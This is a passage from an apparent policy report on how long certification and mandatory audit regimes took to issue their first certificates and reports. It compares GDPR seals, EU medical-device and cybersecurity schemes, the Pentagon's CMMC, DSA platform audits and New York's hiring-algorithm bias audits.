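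The change of version will take until the end of 2029. Certifiers must finish work under version 60 by the end of 2026, but certificates issued under it remain valid until they expire.

### How much companies use it

The EDPB's public register, *Certification Mechanisms and Data Protection Seals and Marks*, has 17 entries but fewer schemes, because some entries are accreditation requirements for certification bodies and Europrivacy appears twice. The register includes European seals from three owners: Europrivacy, the German company EuroPriSe Cert and the Dutch company Brand Compliance. Several national schemes are much narrower, such as Germany's AUDITOR, which covers cloud services.

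CNIL's *GDPR and Data Protection Act certifications* (2026), a map by the French data protection authority, includes schemes from Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Germany, Austria, Greece and France. It also includes French certificates for data protection officers and training providers, which are not Article 42 certificates, and a French scheme for processors (companies that handle data on someone else's behalf) that was still "upcoming" in January 2026. EDPB's *Certification* lists eight opinions on new criteria between December 2024 and April 2026, a faster pace than in 2022, when there were two national opinions and one European approval.

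The number of schemes is a poor measure of uptake, because a scheme can have approved criteria and no certificates. When the Dutch authority approved Brand Compliance's national criteria after years of development, the company still needed accreditation, according to its *Approval BC 5701 GDPR standard*. An undated company page, *The GDPR certification*, tells customers that the Netherlands has no accredited GDPR certification and therefore no official certificate.

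The EDPB's register does not list individual certificates, and most of the publicly known ones were announced by the companies involved. Besides PwC and Allianz, they include Aindo, an Italian firm that uses generative AI to produce data. DNV says Aindo was the first company it certified under Europrivacy. These announcements are not enough to estimate the total number of certificates, and they come from the firms most eager to publicise a seal. PwC had another reason to be interested, because it sells advice on regulation and its data protection officer was a certified Europrivacy implementer.

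The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) offers better evidence that use was low, at least until that year. Businesses told the Commission that certification was not widely used and blamed a slow and complex development process. The Commission asked the EDPB and the national authorities to give clear timelines for approvals. EU Cloud CoC's *Echoes of Synergy* quotes this request favourably, but EU Cloud CoC has an interest in the matter because it promotes a code of conduct that depends on the same authorities.

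The Data Privacy Framework, which asks far less of companies, signed up thousands of them in its first few years.

### The British schemes

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's certification rules in its own law after leaving the EU, but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) now approves schemes without sending them to the EDPB. It approved its first three sets of criteria on 19 August 2021, according to Hunton's *UK ICO Approves the First UK GDPR Certification Scheme Criteria*. Luxembourg adopted GDPR-CARPA nine months later.

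The British criteria are also much narrower. One scheme, from the trade body ADISA, covers companies that wipe personal data from old computers and photocopiers before reuse or destruction. Another covers tools that check people's ages online, and a third covers services that must be suitable for children. Defining and testing "deleted from a hard drive" is easier than writing criteria for any use of personal data by any kind of business.

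The ICO approved the ADISA scheme quickly, but by October 2021 it had not yet named a certification body for it, according to *New schemes* (2021) from ICAEW, an accountants' institute. Approvals also slowed. A scheme for law firms in February 2024 was only the fifth, Lexis+ reports. *Petitioning the ICO*, an online petition from someone in the IT disposal trade, complains that scheme owners and certifiers have to explain and promote the schemes by themselves, and asks the ICO to make companies use them. The petitioner would profit from that, but the request still suggests that too few companies were using the schemes voluntarily.

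The ICO's *Certification schemes register* says that existing approvals remain valid but are under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on 19 June 2025. The criteria may therefore change for companies that have already invested in one of these certificates.

### Why it took eight years

The EDPB finished its main guidance 37 months after the GDPR was adopted. It approved Europrivacy 40 months later, and PwC received its certificate 20 months after that. The work in these periods overlapped, because people worked on the schemes while they waited for the guidance. Almost four-fifths of the 97 months passed before any European seal had approved criteria.

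The two layers of approval explain only part of the delay. The Board took four months over GDPR-CARPA, out of almost four years between the first consultation and adoption. The United Kingdom, which has one layer, finished nine months sooner, but its criteria were easier. The Board's review also found faults. In September 2022, it concluded that EuroPriSe's national criteria, which apply only to processors, might lead to inconsistent application of the GDPR. EFDPO's *New EDPB opinion on certification criteria* (2022) reproduces the Board's announcement that the criteria needed a number of changes. EuroPriSe later obtained a European seal as well.

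Writing the criteria was harder. Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum told the IAPP in 2018 that, under the EDPB's draft guidance, criteria had to address the lawfulness of the processing, people's rights over their data, breach reporting, security and more, which "more or less covers the entire legislation". *Data Protection Certification Mechanisms*, a study by Tilburg University and the research organisation TNO for the European Commission, identified a related uncertainty. The GDPR is clear that certifiers examine processing operations, but not whether a scheme covers one duty, such as security, or all of them. Kamara, writing when no European seal yet existed, blamed much of the delay on such gaps in the articles and on the authorities' lack of experience with certification.

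Many GDPR duties also depend on words like "appropriate", which an auditor cannot directly measure. GDPR-CARPA therefore lets each company choose the measures that suit it, and the auditor checks that they meet the criteria and work in practice. For security, the auditor checks only that the company has a system for choosing and running security measures, and the CNPD advises anyone who wants assurance about the measures themselves to look for another certificate. The scheme also excludes processing aimed specifically at children under 16, data about criminal convictions, and operations that several companies control jointly. Although the CNPD had almost four years and complete control of the drafting, its scheme still leaves out some of the cases that people would most like checked.

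Disagreement between countries made European criteria even harder to set. The European Commission found in 2024 that national authorities continued to interpret key concepts differently, including whether an organisation is a controller, which decides how data is used, or a processor. Certification criteria depend on that distinction because controllers and processors have different duties. National laws also differ, for instance on health data and the age at which a child can consent. Even under a European seal such as Europrivacy, each applicant must therefore write a report on the national rules that apply to its operation and how it complies with them. The EDPB warns applicants not to treat the scheme owner's list of national rules as complete.

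Accreditation took up most of the last 20 months. Article 43 had let member states choose who accredits certifiers, and each authority could set its own requirements, so certifiers had no single procedure to follow even once criteria were approved. ACCREDIA quickly produced a procedure for Italy, but making it usable in other countries took much longer. The Dutch case suggests that accreditation also delayed schemes that had to satisfy only one country.

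Weak demand is the hardest explanation to test, since nobody could buy a European seal before 2024. There were early signs of it. John Howie, a privacy specialist on the same IAPP panel in 2018, predicted that businesses would complain about the cost, although Breitbarth expected them to be eager for certification. Anonos's certificate shows that some companies wanted a seal for marketing, but an unofficial one was enough for that. A company seeking the official seal has to pay for an audit and accept a contract, and still gets no presumption of compliance. A private scheme owner also has to fund years of drafting before earning anything from certificates. This may be why the two earliest schemes both had public backing, one from an EU research budget and the other from a regulator.

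The years of review had a practical benefit, because a European seal is valid everywhere in the EEA. Europrivacy's owner promised recognition in every member state in its 2022 release. A Hungarian certifier could certify a firm in Luxembourg and also cover Allianz's operations in Austria and Italy. By contrast, GDPR-CARPA is open only to organisations established in Luxembourg. Europrivacy had been able to offer certificates in 2018 without the years of review, but no authority had to take them into account.

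Recognition did not have to take this long. The EU had recognised Safe Harbor declarations in every member state by a single Commission decision, without anyone checking the companies first. Article 42 was slow mainly because the authorities had to agree on what a certifier should check, and a seal that all of them accept could hardly exist without that agreement. The 20 months after October 2022 are harder to justify, because by then the authorities had agreed on the criteria and companies were waiting for a certifier with permission to apply them.

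## How long medical-device, cybersecurity and defence schemes took

The first European seal under the GDPR took eight years. Schemes for medical devices, cybersecurity products and American defence contractors all issued their first certificates sooner, but the cybersecurity and defence schemes still took at least five years. The medical-device scheme started much faster, then built up such a backlog that the EU gave manufacturers years of extra time.

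A scheme has to get through four stages before anyone holds a certificate. Someone writes the criteria, someone sets the rules for assessors, an authority accredits or designates the first assessors, and those assessors carry out the first assessments. Even then, companies may wait a long time because there are too few assessors, and faster lawmaking does not fix that shortage.

### Medical devices

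The EU adopted its Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on 5 April 2017. Notified bodies had checked the riskier devices, such as pacemakers and artificial hips, under directives from the 1990s, but the scandal over PIP's breast implants had damaged confidence in these bodies. The MDR made every notified body apply for designation again under stricter rules. Its annexes contain the safety requirements for devices and the rules for notified bodies, so the first two stages were largely complete when it was adopted.

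National authorities could designate bodies from November 2017, according to AgencyIQ's *The devil is in the details*. The first was BSI, a British standards and certification company. MedTech Europe's *First Notified Body (BSI UK) is notified under the MDR* (2019) dates BSI's entry in the European Commission's database to 21 January 2019, about six months earlier than the industry had expected. AgencyIQ puts the designation in April 2019, but that must be a mistake, because Mulero's *EU Lists First Notified Body Under MDR* (2019) reported it in January. BSI says it issued the first MDR certificate to a client in 2019 but does not give the month. The first certificate therefore took between 21 and 33 months.

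One notified body could not serve the whole market, and the others were designated slowly. The Commission said in January 2020 that 40 of the 49 existing bodies had applied and that 38 on-site inspections had taken place (Brennan, 2020, *EC Discusses Notified Body Designation Progress*). Only nine bodies had been designated by then. Most applicants had apparently been inspected and were still correcting faults or waiting for a decision.

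The MDR was due to apply from 26 May 2020, but the EU postponed it by a year during the pandemic. *German notified body is 13th designated under MDR* (Mezher, 2020) reports that the delay became official the day before the German company mdc became the thirteenth notified body. The company said that preparation, assessment and approval had taken three years. The pandemic also made on-site audits difficult. Mondaq's *MDR notified bodies* counted 23 bodies soon after the new start date. AgencyIQ says that as many as 80 had once been active at the same time under the main directive.

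The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which the Commission paid for, surveys all the notified bodies every few months. Its figures make it possible to follow the queue:

| Date | Notified bodies | Applications so far | Certificates so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 9 | – | – |
| April 2020 | 13 | – | – |
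| Mid-2021 | 23 | 2,721 | 340 |
| March 2023 | 39 | 10,818 | 2,951 |
| February 2024 | 45 | 20,424 | 6,978 |
| February 2025 | 51 | 28,489 | 12,177 |
| February 2026 | 52 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

The mid-2021 figures for applications and certificates are from May. The counts of bodies for 2023 to 2025 may include one or two that check only in vitro diagnostic tests, such as blood tests, which have their own regulation.

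By March 2023 the notified bodies had issued barely one certificate for every four applications. That month the EU extended the deadlines again. Certificates under the old directives would have lapsed in May 2024, but devices relying on them can now stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk. To qualify, a manufacturer generally had to apply to a notified body by 26 May 2024. The number of applications rose by 5,563 between February and June 2024, the largest rise in the series, so the deadline seems to have prompted many manufacturers to apply.

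After a manufacturer applies, it and the notified body sign a contract, which takes less than two months in 65% of cases. Of the bodies that have certified a manufacturer's quality-management system, 62% say certification takes 13 to 18 months after the contract is signed. When the assessors must also examine a product's technical file, 51% say it takes 13 to 18 months and 31% say 19 to 24.

Manufacturers cause a good part of this delay. In February 2026, only 14 of the 52 bodies said that more than half of the submissions they received were complete. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* (2025) summarises an earlier round of the survey, which attributed 58% of the time to the manufacturer and 42% to the notified body. Those figures come from the notified bodies, which have an interest in blaming their clients. Still, they attributed only 30 refusals to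 their own lack of resources, compared with 131 to incomplete applications and 156 to devices outside the scope of their designation.

Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) shows that output grew slowly at first. The association's members, which issue about four-fifths of the certificates, had issued 180 under the MDR by the end of 2020, 2,439 by the end of 2022 and 13,953 by the end of 2025. Growth has slowed. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* cites a study by the consultancy EY that found more than half of the EU's medical-device companies had cut their product ranges because of the complexity of the rules. A shorter queue may therefore partly reflect products that manufacturers have dropped.

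In 2026 the Commission also set the first maximum times for notified bodies to complete each step, according to I3CGlobal's *EU MDR & IVDR Update*. These limits came nine years after the MDR and can speed up only the notified bodies' share of the work.

### Cybersecurity products and the cloud

Under the EU Cybersecurity Act of April 2019, the Commission asks ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to draft a certification scheme, and then adopts the scheme as a regulation. The Act itself contains no criteria for particular products. The Commission made its first request in July 2019.

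That request should have been easy to fulfil. ENISA had to turn the Common Criteria, an established international standard for testing the security of products such as chips and smart cards, into a European scheme called EUCC. According to the French electronics company Thales, 17 member states already used a shared framework based on that standard. Laboratories and national agencies therefore had the methods and experienced staff before the Act existed.

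ENISA drafted the EUCC scheme with a working group of experts from industry and national authorities, according to Help Net Security's *EU adopts first cybersecurity certification scheme for safer tech*. CCLab's *EUCC candidate scheme for ICT products released for public consultation* announced a public consultation that ran through July 2020. The Commission adopted the scheme in January 2024, three and a half years after the consultation. The scheme took effect on 27 February 2024, though ENISA gives that as the date of adoption. Member states could issue certificates from 27 February 2025.

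Accreditation took place during that last year. The testing company atsec announced in February 2025 that it was the first accredited assessment body for EUCC. ENISA's *First EUCC Cybersecurity Certificates Set Sails from France* (2025) announced the first two certificates on 2 April 2025, just under six years after the Act. ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, issued them. SecurityInformed (2025) reports that the French laboratory SERMA carried out the evaluations and that the certificates are valid for five years. *Our First EUCC Certificate*, by atsec, describes a later certificate, for a program that erases files, as evidence that private certifiers can now work under the scheme too.

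The scheme for cloud services, EUCS, has gone much worse. ENISA published a draft in December 2020, and governments then argued about who should qualify for the highest level of certificate. France and several other countries wanted to reserve it for EU-headquartered providers that foreign governments could not compel to hand over data. This would have excluded the large American cloud companies. The Netherlands and others objected that the requirement would restrict competition and had little to do with technical security. A 2024 draft dropped it, and France opposed the change. By early 2026 the Commission had still not adopted the scheme.

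Some governments wanted the certificate to show that a cloud service was well protected against hackers, while others also wanted it to show independence from the United States. Better test methods would not have settled this dispute, because it is easy to check where a provider has its headquarters.

In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would normally give ENISA twelve months to draft a scheme and would deal with risky foreign suppliers under separate rules. Handling supplier risk outside the certification schemes might prevent another dispute like the one over EUCS. The time limit looks less useful, judging by EUCC, because ENISA had a draft ready for consultation about a year after the request and most of the delay came later.

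### American defence contractors

The US Defense Department buys from about 200,000 companies. Many of them hold controlled unclassified information, such as engineering drawings, which is sensitive but not secret. The department has required contractors to meet 110 security requirements for this information since 2016, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. For years the department relied on the companies to assess themselves.

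In 2019 the department's Inspector General found that contractors were not consistently meeting the requirements. That December, Congress told the department to develop a consistent framework for contractors' cybersecurity, which became the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC).

The first version, from 2020, had five levels. An interim rule took effect on 30 November 2020, and the department gave a new private organisation, now called the Cyber AB, a contract to accredit assessors. Contractors objected to the complexity and to the cost of outside assessments, especially the small businesses that make up about three-quarters of the industry. In November 2021 the department announced a simpler version, which cut the levels to three and allowed more self-assessment:

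| Level | Information held | Security requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company or, for defence-related information, an accredited outside organisation, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical controlled information | 134 | Government assessors, every three years |

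At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies.

The department took almost three more years to turn this version into a final rule, issued in October 2024. A second rule, issued in September 2025, put the requirements into contracts from 10 November 2025. In the first phase, contractors only had to assess themselves. Outside assessments were to become a general requirement for the relevant Level 2 contracts on 10 November 2026, followed by Level 3 in 2027 and the full programme in 2028.

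An organisation must meet 12 requirements before it can start work as an outside assessor, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025). GAO describes one of these, which is that government assessors must first examine the organisation's own computer systems. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)*, the organisation then assesses contractors and issues their certificates.

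No official source gives the date of the first certificate. It cannot have been issued before 16 December 2024, when the first final rule took effect, and NSF's *Is your supply chain ready for CMMC Level 2* reports 431 certificates by late October 2025. The first certificate therefore came between five and six years after the 2019 law.

The numbers then grew steadily from a very low base. Elevate Consult's *CMMC town hall reveals critical Level 2 updates for defense contractors* reports the Cyber AB's figures for February 2026, when 896 companies had final certificates and 36 had conditional ones. In spring 2026, Infonaligy's *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification* (2026) put the total at 1,042. Infonaligy sells help with CMMC and used the figure to urge customers to act quickly, but it is consistent with the earlier figures. *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor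 Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* (Smith, 2026) reports 92 authorised assessor organisations in December 2025, and the number had reached 103 by March.

The department suspended the second phase on 13 July 2026, four months before it was due to begin. The official reason was that the cost of compliance was driving innovative companies out of the defence industry, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026). National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026) reports that all later milestones are also "in abeyance until further notice". Officials must also remove outside assessments from existing contracts, according to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026). The 110 requirements still apply, and the department enforces them through self-assessments and some government checks.

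The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). These were mostly companies that would have had to pay for the assessments, so their support is unsurprising. Davies also wanted the programme to depend less on assessments at a single point in time, a weakness Breitbarth had criticised in GDPR certificates in 2018.

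Certification can still be expensive for small firms. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that the head of a five-person company told a congressional hearing on 18 November that he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, repairs and the assessment. The department's highest estimate in 2021 for the assessment alone was $117,768. He and other witnesses wanted officials to mark sensitive information more carefully so that fewer companies would need an assessment. He said that the department's reform task force had reached the same conclusion. The task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but the pause was still in force at the time of the hearing.

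Some contractors have continued to pursue certification despite the Phase 2 pause. In a survey by Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments, 78% of respondents were continuing towards certification or already had an outside certificate. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports that only 11% of subcontractors said their main contractor had paused its own CMMC requirements. Redspin has an interest in the result, and people who answer such a survey probably care more about certification than most. Still, the survey suggests that large customers can sustain some demand when the government pauses its own requirements.

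### The four stages side by side

The figures in brackets are years since the law's adoption.

| Stage | GDPR (European seal) | Medical devices (MDR) | Cybersecurity products (EUCC) | Defence contractors (CMMC Level 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law adopted | April 2016 | April 2017 | April 2019 | December 2019 |
| Criteria | October 2022 (6.5) | In the law (0) | January 2024 (4.8) | 110 requirements already in force since 2016; final programme rule in October 2024 (4.8) |
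| Rules for assessors | Guidance in June 2019 (3.1); European procedure in 2024 (about 8) | In the law (0) | January 2024 (4.8) | October 2024 (4.8) |
| Accreditation or designation | 2024 (about 8) | January 2019 (1.8) | February 2025 (5.8) | Began before the final rule; accreditor under contract from November 2020 (0.9) |
| First certificate | June 2024 (8.1) | 2019 (1.8 to 2.7) | April 2025 (6.0) | December 2024 to October 2025 (5.0 to 5.9) |
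| Shortage of assessors afterwards | Little sign of one | Severe; the EU extended its deadlines | Too early to tell | Widely predicted, but the department suspended the requirement first |

Outside medical devices, schemes spent most of their time settling the criteria and giving them legal force. About four-fifths of EUCC's time to first certificate passed before an authority approved the criteria, as with the GDPR. This stage took almost five years for both EUCC and CMMC, even though both could start from existing technical requirements. The EU's slow approval process delayed EUCC, while CMMC was delayed because contractors objected to the cost and the US Department of Defense started again.

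The MDR looks much faster partly because the count starts after its text was agreed. The Commission proposed it in September 2012, and governments spent more than four years negotiating the text, including the annexes. Measured from the proposal, the first certificate took between six and a little over seven years. The MDR also had dozens of experienced notified bodies to draw on. A new field starts with neither an agreed text nor experienced certification bodies.

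Some stages can run in parallel. The MDR and EUCC each set the criteria and the rules for assessors in one legal text. EUCC also left a year between entry into force and first use, during which assessors could seek accreditation and laboratories could prepare. The first certificates came five weeks after they became legally possible, which suggests that much of the testing had been done beforehand. Under the GDPR, guidance and drafting overlapped, but the common accreditation procedure had to wait for approved criteria.

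CMMC went furthest in starting early. The Cyber AB was building a workforce of assessors years before the final rule, and contractors earned hundreds of certificates within a year of it. The risk is that the rules may change. People who prepared for the five-level version in 2020 had to adjust to a different version a year later.

### How long is the queue?

Once assessors are at work, a simple formula gives a rough waiting time in years:

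waiting time = applicants ÷ (assessors × assessments per assessor per year)

The medical-device figures are the best test of it. The 52 notified bodies issued 5,833 certificates in the year to February 2026, or about 112 each. Subtracting all certificates and the 989 refusals from the 32,898 applications leaves 13,899 that might still be waiting:

13,899 ÷ (52 × 112) ≈ 2.4 years

This is probably too high, because 9,724 of the applications were requests to change an existing certificate. If notified bodies had dealt with all of those without issuing a new certificate, only 4,175 applications would be left:

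4,175 ÷ (52 × 112) ≈ 0.7 years

The notified bodies' own answers, mostly 13 to 18 months, fall between the two results. The calculation can't be much more precise because one application can lead to several certificates, manufacturers withdraw some applications, and a few notified bodies changed how they count.

More assessors would help less than the formula implies. If a certificate takes 18 months and the notified body accounts for 42% of that time, or about seven and a half months, doubling its speed would save the manufacturer less than four months. The other 58% depends on how quickly the manufacturer supplies a complete file and answers questions.

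For CMMC, the result depends almost entirely on who counts as an applicant. Secureframe's *CMMC ecosystem* reports that 103 organisations issued about 178 certificates in March 2026, which is about 21 a year for each. The Defense Department estimates that roughly 80,000 contractors will need Level 2, as NSF reports, and about 79,000 of them had no certificate:

79,000 ÷ (103 × 21) ≈ 37 years

But most of those contractors had not applied. The Cyber AB counted 110 assessments in progress in February, and at the March rate assessors would finish that many in under three weeks. That count excludes companies that had booked an assessment but not begun it, so the real wait was longer, though probably far less than 37 years.

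Industry sources disagree about whether CMMC certification is held back more by a shortage of assessors or by contractors' lack of readiness. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, cites experts who want thousands of assessor organisations instead of about a hundred. Secureframe's *CMMC Ecosystem by the Numbers* attributes the problem to contractors' lack of readiness. In February 2026, for example, the number of new certificates fell by 43% from the previous month, while the number of qualified individual assessors grew by 9%. Secureframe has a commercial interest in this explanation because it sells software that helps contractors get ready, but the figures do support the explanation for early 2026, when most contractors could still assess themselves.

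These figures are much weaker evidence of what would have happened once outside assessment became compulsory. Certificates last three years, so 80,000 contractors would need about 26,700 assessments a year, more than twelve times the March rate. If each assessment organisation did 21 a year, nearly 1,300 would be needed. Existing organisations could perhaps do far more if enough contractors were ready, but nobody has tested how many they can do.

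GAO had warned in March 2026 that the department relied on private assessors but had not assessed and documented what it would do if there were too few of them. Officials said they could issue waivers, but GAO replied that frequent waivers could undermine the programme's purpose. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for a shortage, and four months later it suspended the requirement altogether.

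## Audits required by law without accredited auditors

Lawmakers can avoid waiting for accredited assessors by requiring audits that unaccredited auditors may perform. The EU did this for the largest online platforms, and New York City did it for software that screens job applicants. The EU's law produced thousands of pages of audit reports in just over two years, though readers can't easily compare them. New York's law also took effect quickly, but few employers published an audit.

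### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted on 19 October 2022, requires online platforms to let users report illegal content and to explain their moderation decisions, among other things. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as risks to fundamental rights, public debate and public health. Under Article 37, each of these companies must hire and pay an independent auditor at least once a year to check its compliance with all these duties and with any code of conduct it has joined.

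Auditors must have technical expertise and no conflicts of interest, and the law limits how long one firm can keep auditing the same platform. But no public body approves them in advance. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires the platform itself to check that an auditor qualifies before hiring it, so the audited company does part of an accreditor's job. For example, the platform should ask whether the firm has advised it on its internal controls. A firm that audits the platform's accounts remains eligible. Tech Policy Press noted that many of the chosen firms already had relationships with the platforms.

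The platform must give the auditor access to its data, systems, staff and premises, and may not influence the auditor's choice of methods. The auditor must reach reasonable assurance, the more demanding of the two levels that accountants use. For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The platform later publishes the report and an account of how it has responded to the auditor's recommendations.

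The Commission designated the first 19 services in April 2023. The first audit period ran from 25 August 2023 to 25 August 2024, according to Holistic AI's *The conclusion of the first independent DSA audit period*. Digital Policy Alert records that the detailed audit rules entered into force only on 22 February 2024, when almost half of the audit period had passed. Even so, the first reports came out in late November 2024, 25 months after the law's adoption.

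The large accountancy firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits. The consultancy FTI audited X, and Holistic AI, which specialises in AI governance, audited Wikipedia. Deloitte counted almost 3,000 pages in all. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025), the 17 reports from the accountancy firms followed the assurance standard ISAE 3000, but it was unclear which standard the other two used.

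### Why almost everyone failed

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds:

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion: positive | 0 | 1 |
| Overall opinion: positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion: negative | 16 | 19 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
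| Conclusions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

*From regulation to reality*, an earlier article by KPMG staff in Compact, counted 18 negative reports in the first round, apparently because it included the two without an overall opinion.

The overall opinions look alarming mainly because of the rule that one failure is enough. Suppose that a platform has 50 duties and a 6% chance of failing each, independently of the others. Its chance of a clean report is

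0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about one in twenty. Real failures cluster, so the true chance is probably higher, but an overall opinion that nearly everyone fails tells the public little about which platforms are worse.

The conclusions on individual duties are more informative, though the improvement in the second round is partly doubtful. That round included four more platforms, and the percentages leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion, so withholding a negative conclusion makes the results look better. X's results changed in this way. In the first round, FTI gave X negative conclusions on its handling of systemic risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations and hired another accountancy firm, BDO, which withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating X. X had no negative conclusions in the second round.

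### One law, several methods

The most consequential difference between the auditors was how they treated open investigations. Albert (2025) explains in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO belong to an industry coalition called the European Contact Group. The group advised auditors, in many cases, not to judge a platform's compliance with a duty while the Commission was investigating it. Its stated reason was that the Commission might have important evidence that the auditor had not seen. Albert suspects that the firms also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

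In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel counts 14 provisions on which EY gave no conclusion for Facebook, including the main ones on systemic risk. He finds no basis in Article 37 for these gaps, especially since EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. The Commission's regulation allows an auditor to reach no conclusion if it is unable to, and requires it to explain why. But the regulation also requires auditors to gather more evidence when outside information raises reasonable doubts, and an official investigation seems a good reason for doubt. An auditor can reach conclusions on these duties during an investigation, as FTI did for X.

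Auditors differed in how EU investigations affected their overall opinions. In the second round of audits, the auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion because of the investigations, while KPMG reports that X received a negative opinion for the same reason. X had no negative conclusions, although the Commission's regulation requires at least one for a negative opinion.

Platforms in the same position could also get different audit results on duties that nobody could yet test. In the first year, for example, the Commission had not published its list of out-of-court bodies for settling users' disputes. Zalando's auditor declined to give a conclusion on the duty involving these bodies, while others left it out of the audit or gave a positive conclusion because the platform had prepared as far as it could.

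Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in the first round of audits and the highest share of any platform in the second, apparently with the same auditor. The counting method explains part of the increase. Wikipedia's auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied that conclusion to every duty within the article, so one failure could count several times.

A deeper problem was that nobody had written the audit criteria. Many DSA duties depend on words such as "promptly", much as the GDPR depends on "appropriate". Holznagel expected auditors to explain what such words require. Instead, EY used the text of the law as the criterion in its Facebook report and added Facebook's own definition where there was one. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. An audit like this mostly checks whether a company follows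 its own reading of the law.

Holznagel blames the auditors for this, not the Commission's regulation. But the regulation requires auditors to base their criteria on the benchmarks the platform supplies. If a platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor has remarks about that benchmark, the conclusion should still be "positive with comments". Auditors could reasonably read this as permission to accept a platform's definitions.

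The consequences are clearest for recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see. Platforms must offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep users' choice of this version, but EY did not mention the problem. EY also said in its YouTube report that it gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of algorithmic systems, and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements. Auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing systemic risks, and seldom checked whether its conclusions were right.

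FTI was more willing to question substance. For example, it ran readability tests on X's terms and conditions. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts online but showing them to fewer people, and FTI criticised it for treating this policy only as a safeguard when it could also create risks. X's results were worse than those of other platforms, but this could be because X broke more rules or because FTI was the better auditor, so a reader cannot safely rank X against Facebook from the first reports.

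Zornetta (2026) reviewed all 19 of those reports in *Beyond Self-Reporting* and contrasted them with financial audits, whose standards developed over decades. She still finds the reports useful as evidence that platforms' mandatory disclosures are unreliable. That is an improvement on Safe Harbor, where outsiders could check only companies' policies.

### Hiring algorithms in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Since 5 July 2023, the city has required employers that use such a tool to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The auditor does not need accreditation. Employers must also post the results publicly and tell candidates about the tool.

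Unlike the DSA, the law concerns a narrow question with a numerical answer. The main measure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool passes 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Ratios below 0.8 are a traditional warning sign in American discrimination cases, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so the public has to judge the published ratios for itself.

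These ratios are less comparable than they look. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can also exclude some historical data, such as data from particular periods, if it discloses the choice.

The bigger problem was that few audits could be found. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. But the law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with no posted audit might use no such tool, might have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or might be breaking the law. Outsiders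 cannot tell which explanation is true, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

This discretion may also skew which audits are published. Nearly all the audits the researchers found reported ratios above 0.8. An employer with a worse result has a reason to decide that its tool falls outside the law, so the published ratios are weak evidence about hiring software in general.

The city's enforcement agency also had trouble spotting violations, particularly when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a New York State Comptroller newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The Comptroller, who audits public bodies, had examined the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025. RiskTemplate's compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), says that the Comptroller's team found 17 potential violations in a review of 32 companies, while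 the agency had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and also criticised the handling of complaints.

Accredited auditors would not have solved this, because an accreditor checks auditors and has no power over an employer that never hires an auditor. The EU avoided the problem by naming the platforms that had to be audited. New York could have required every large employer to declare whether it used a hiring tool, which would at least have given the agency declarations to check.

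### What the faster start bought

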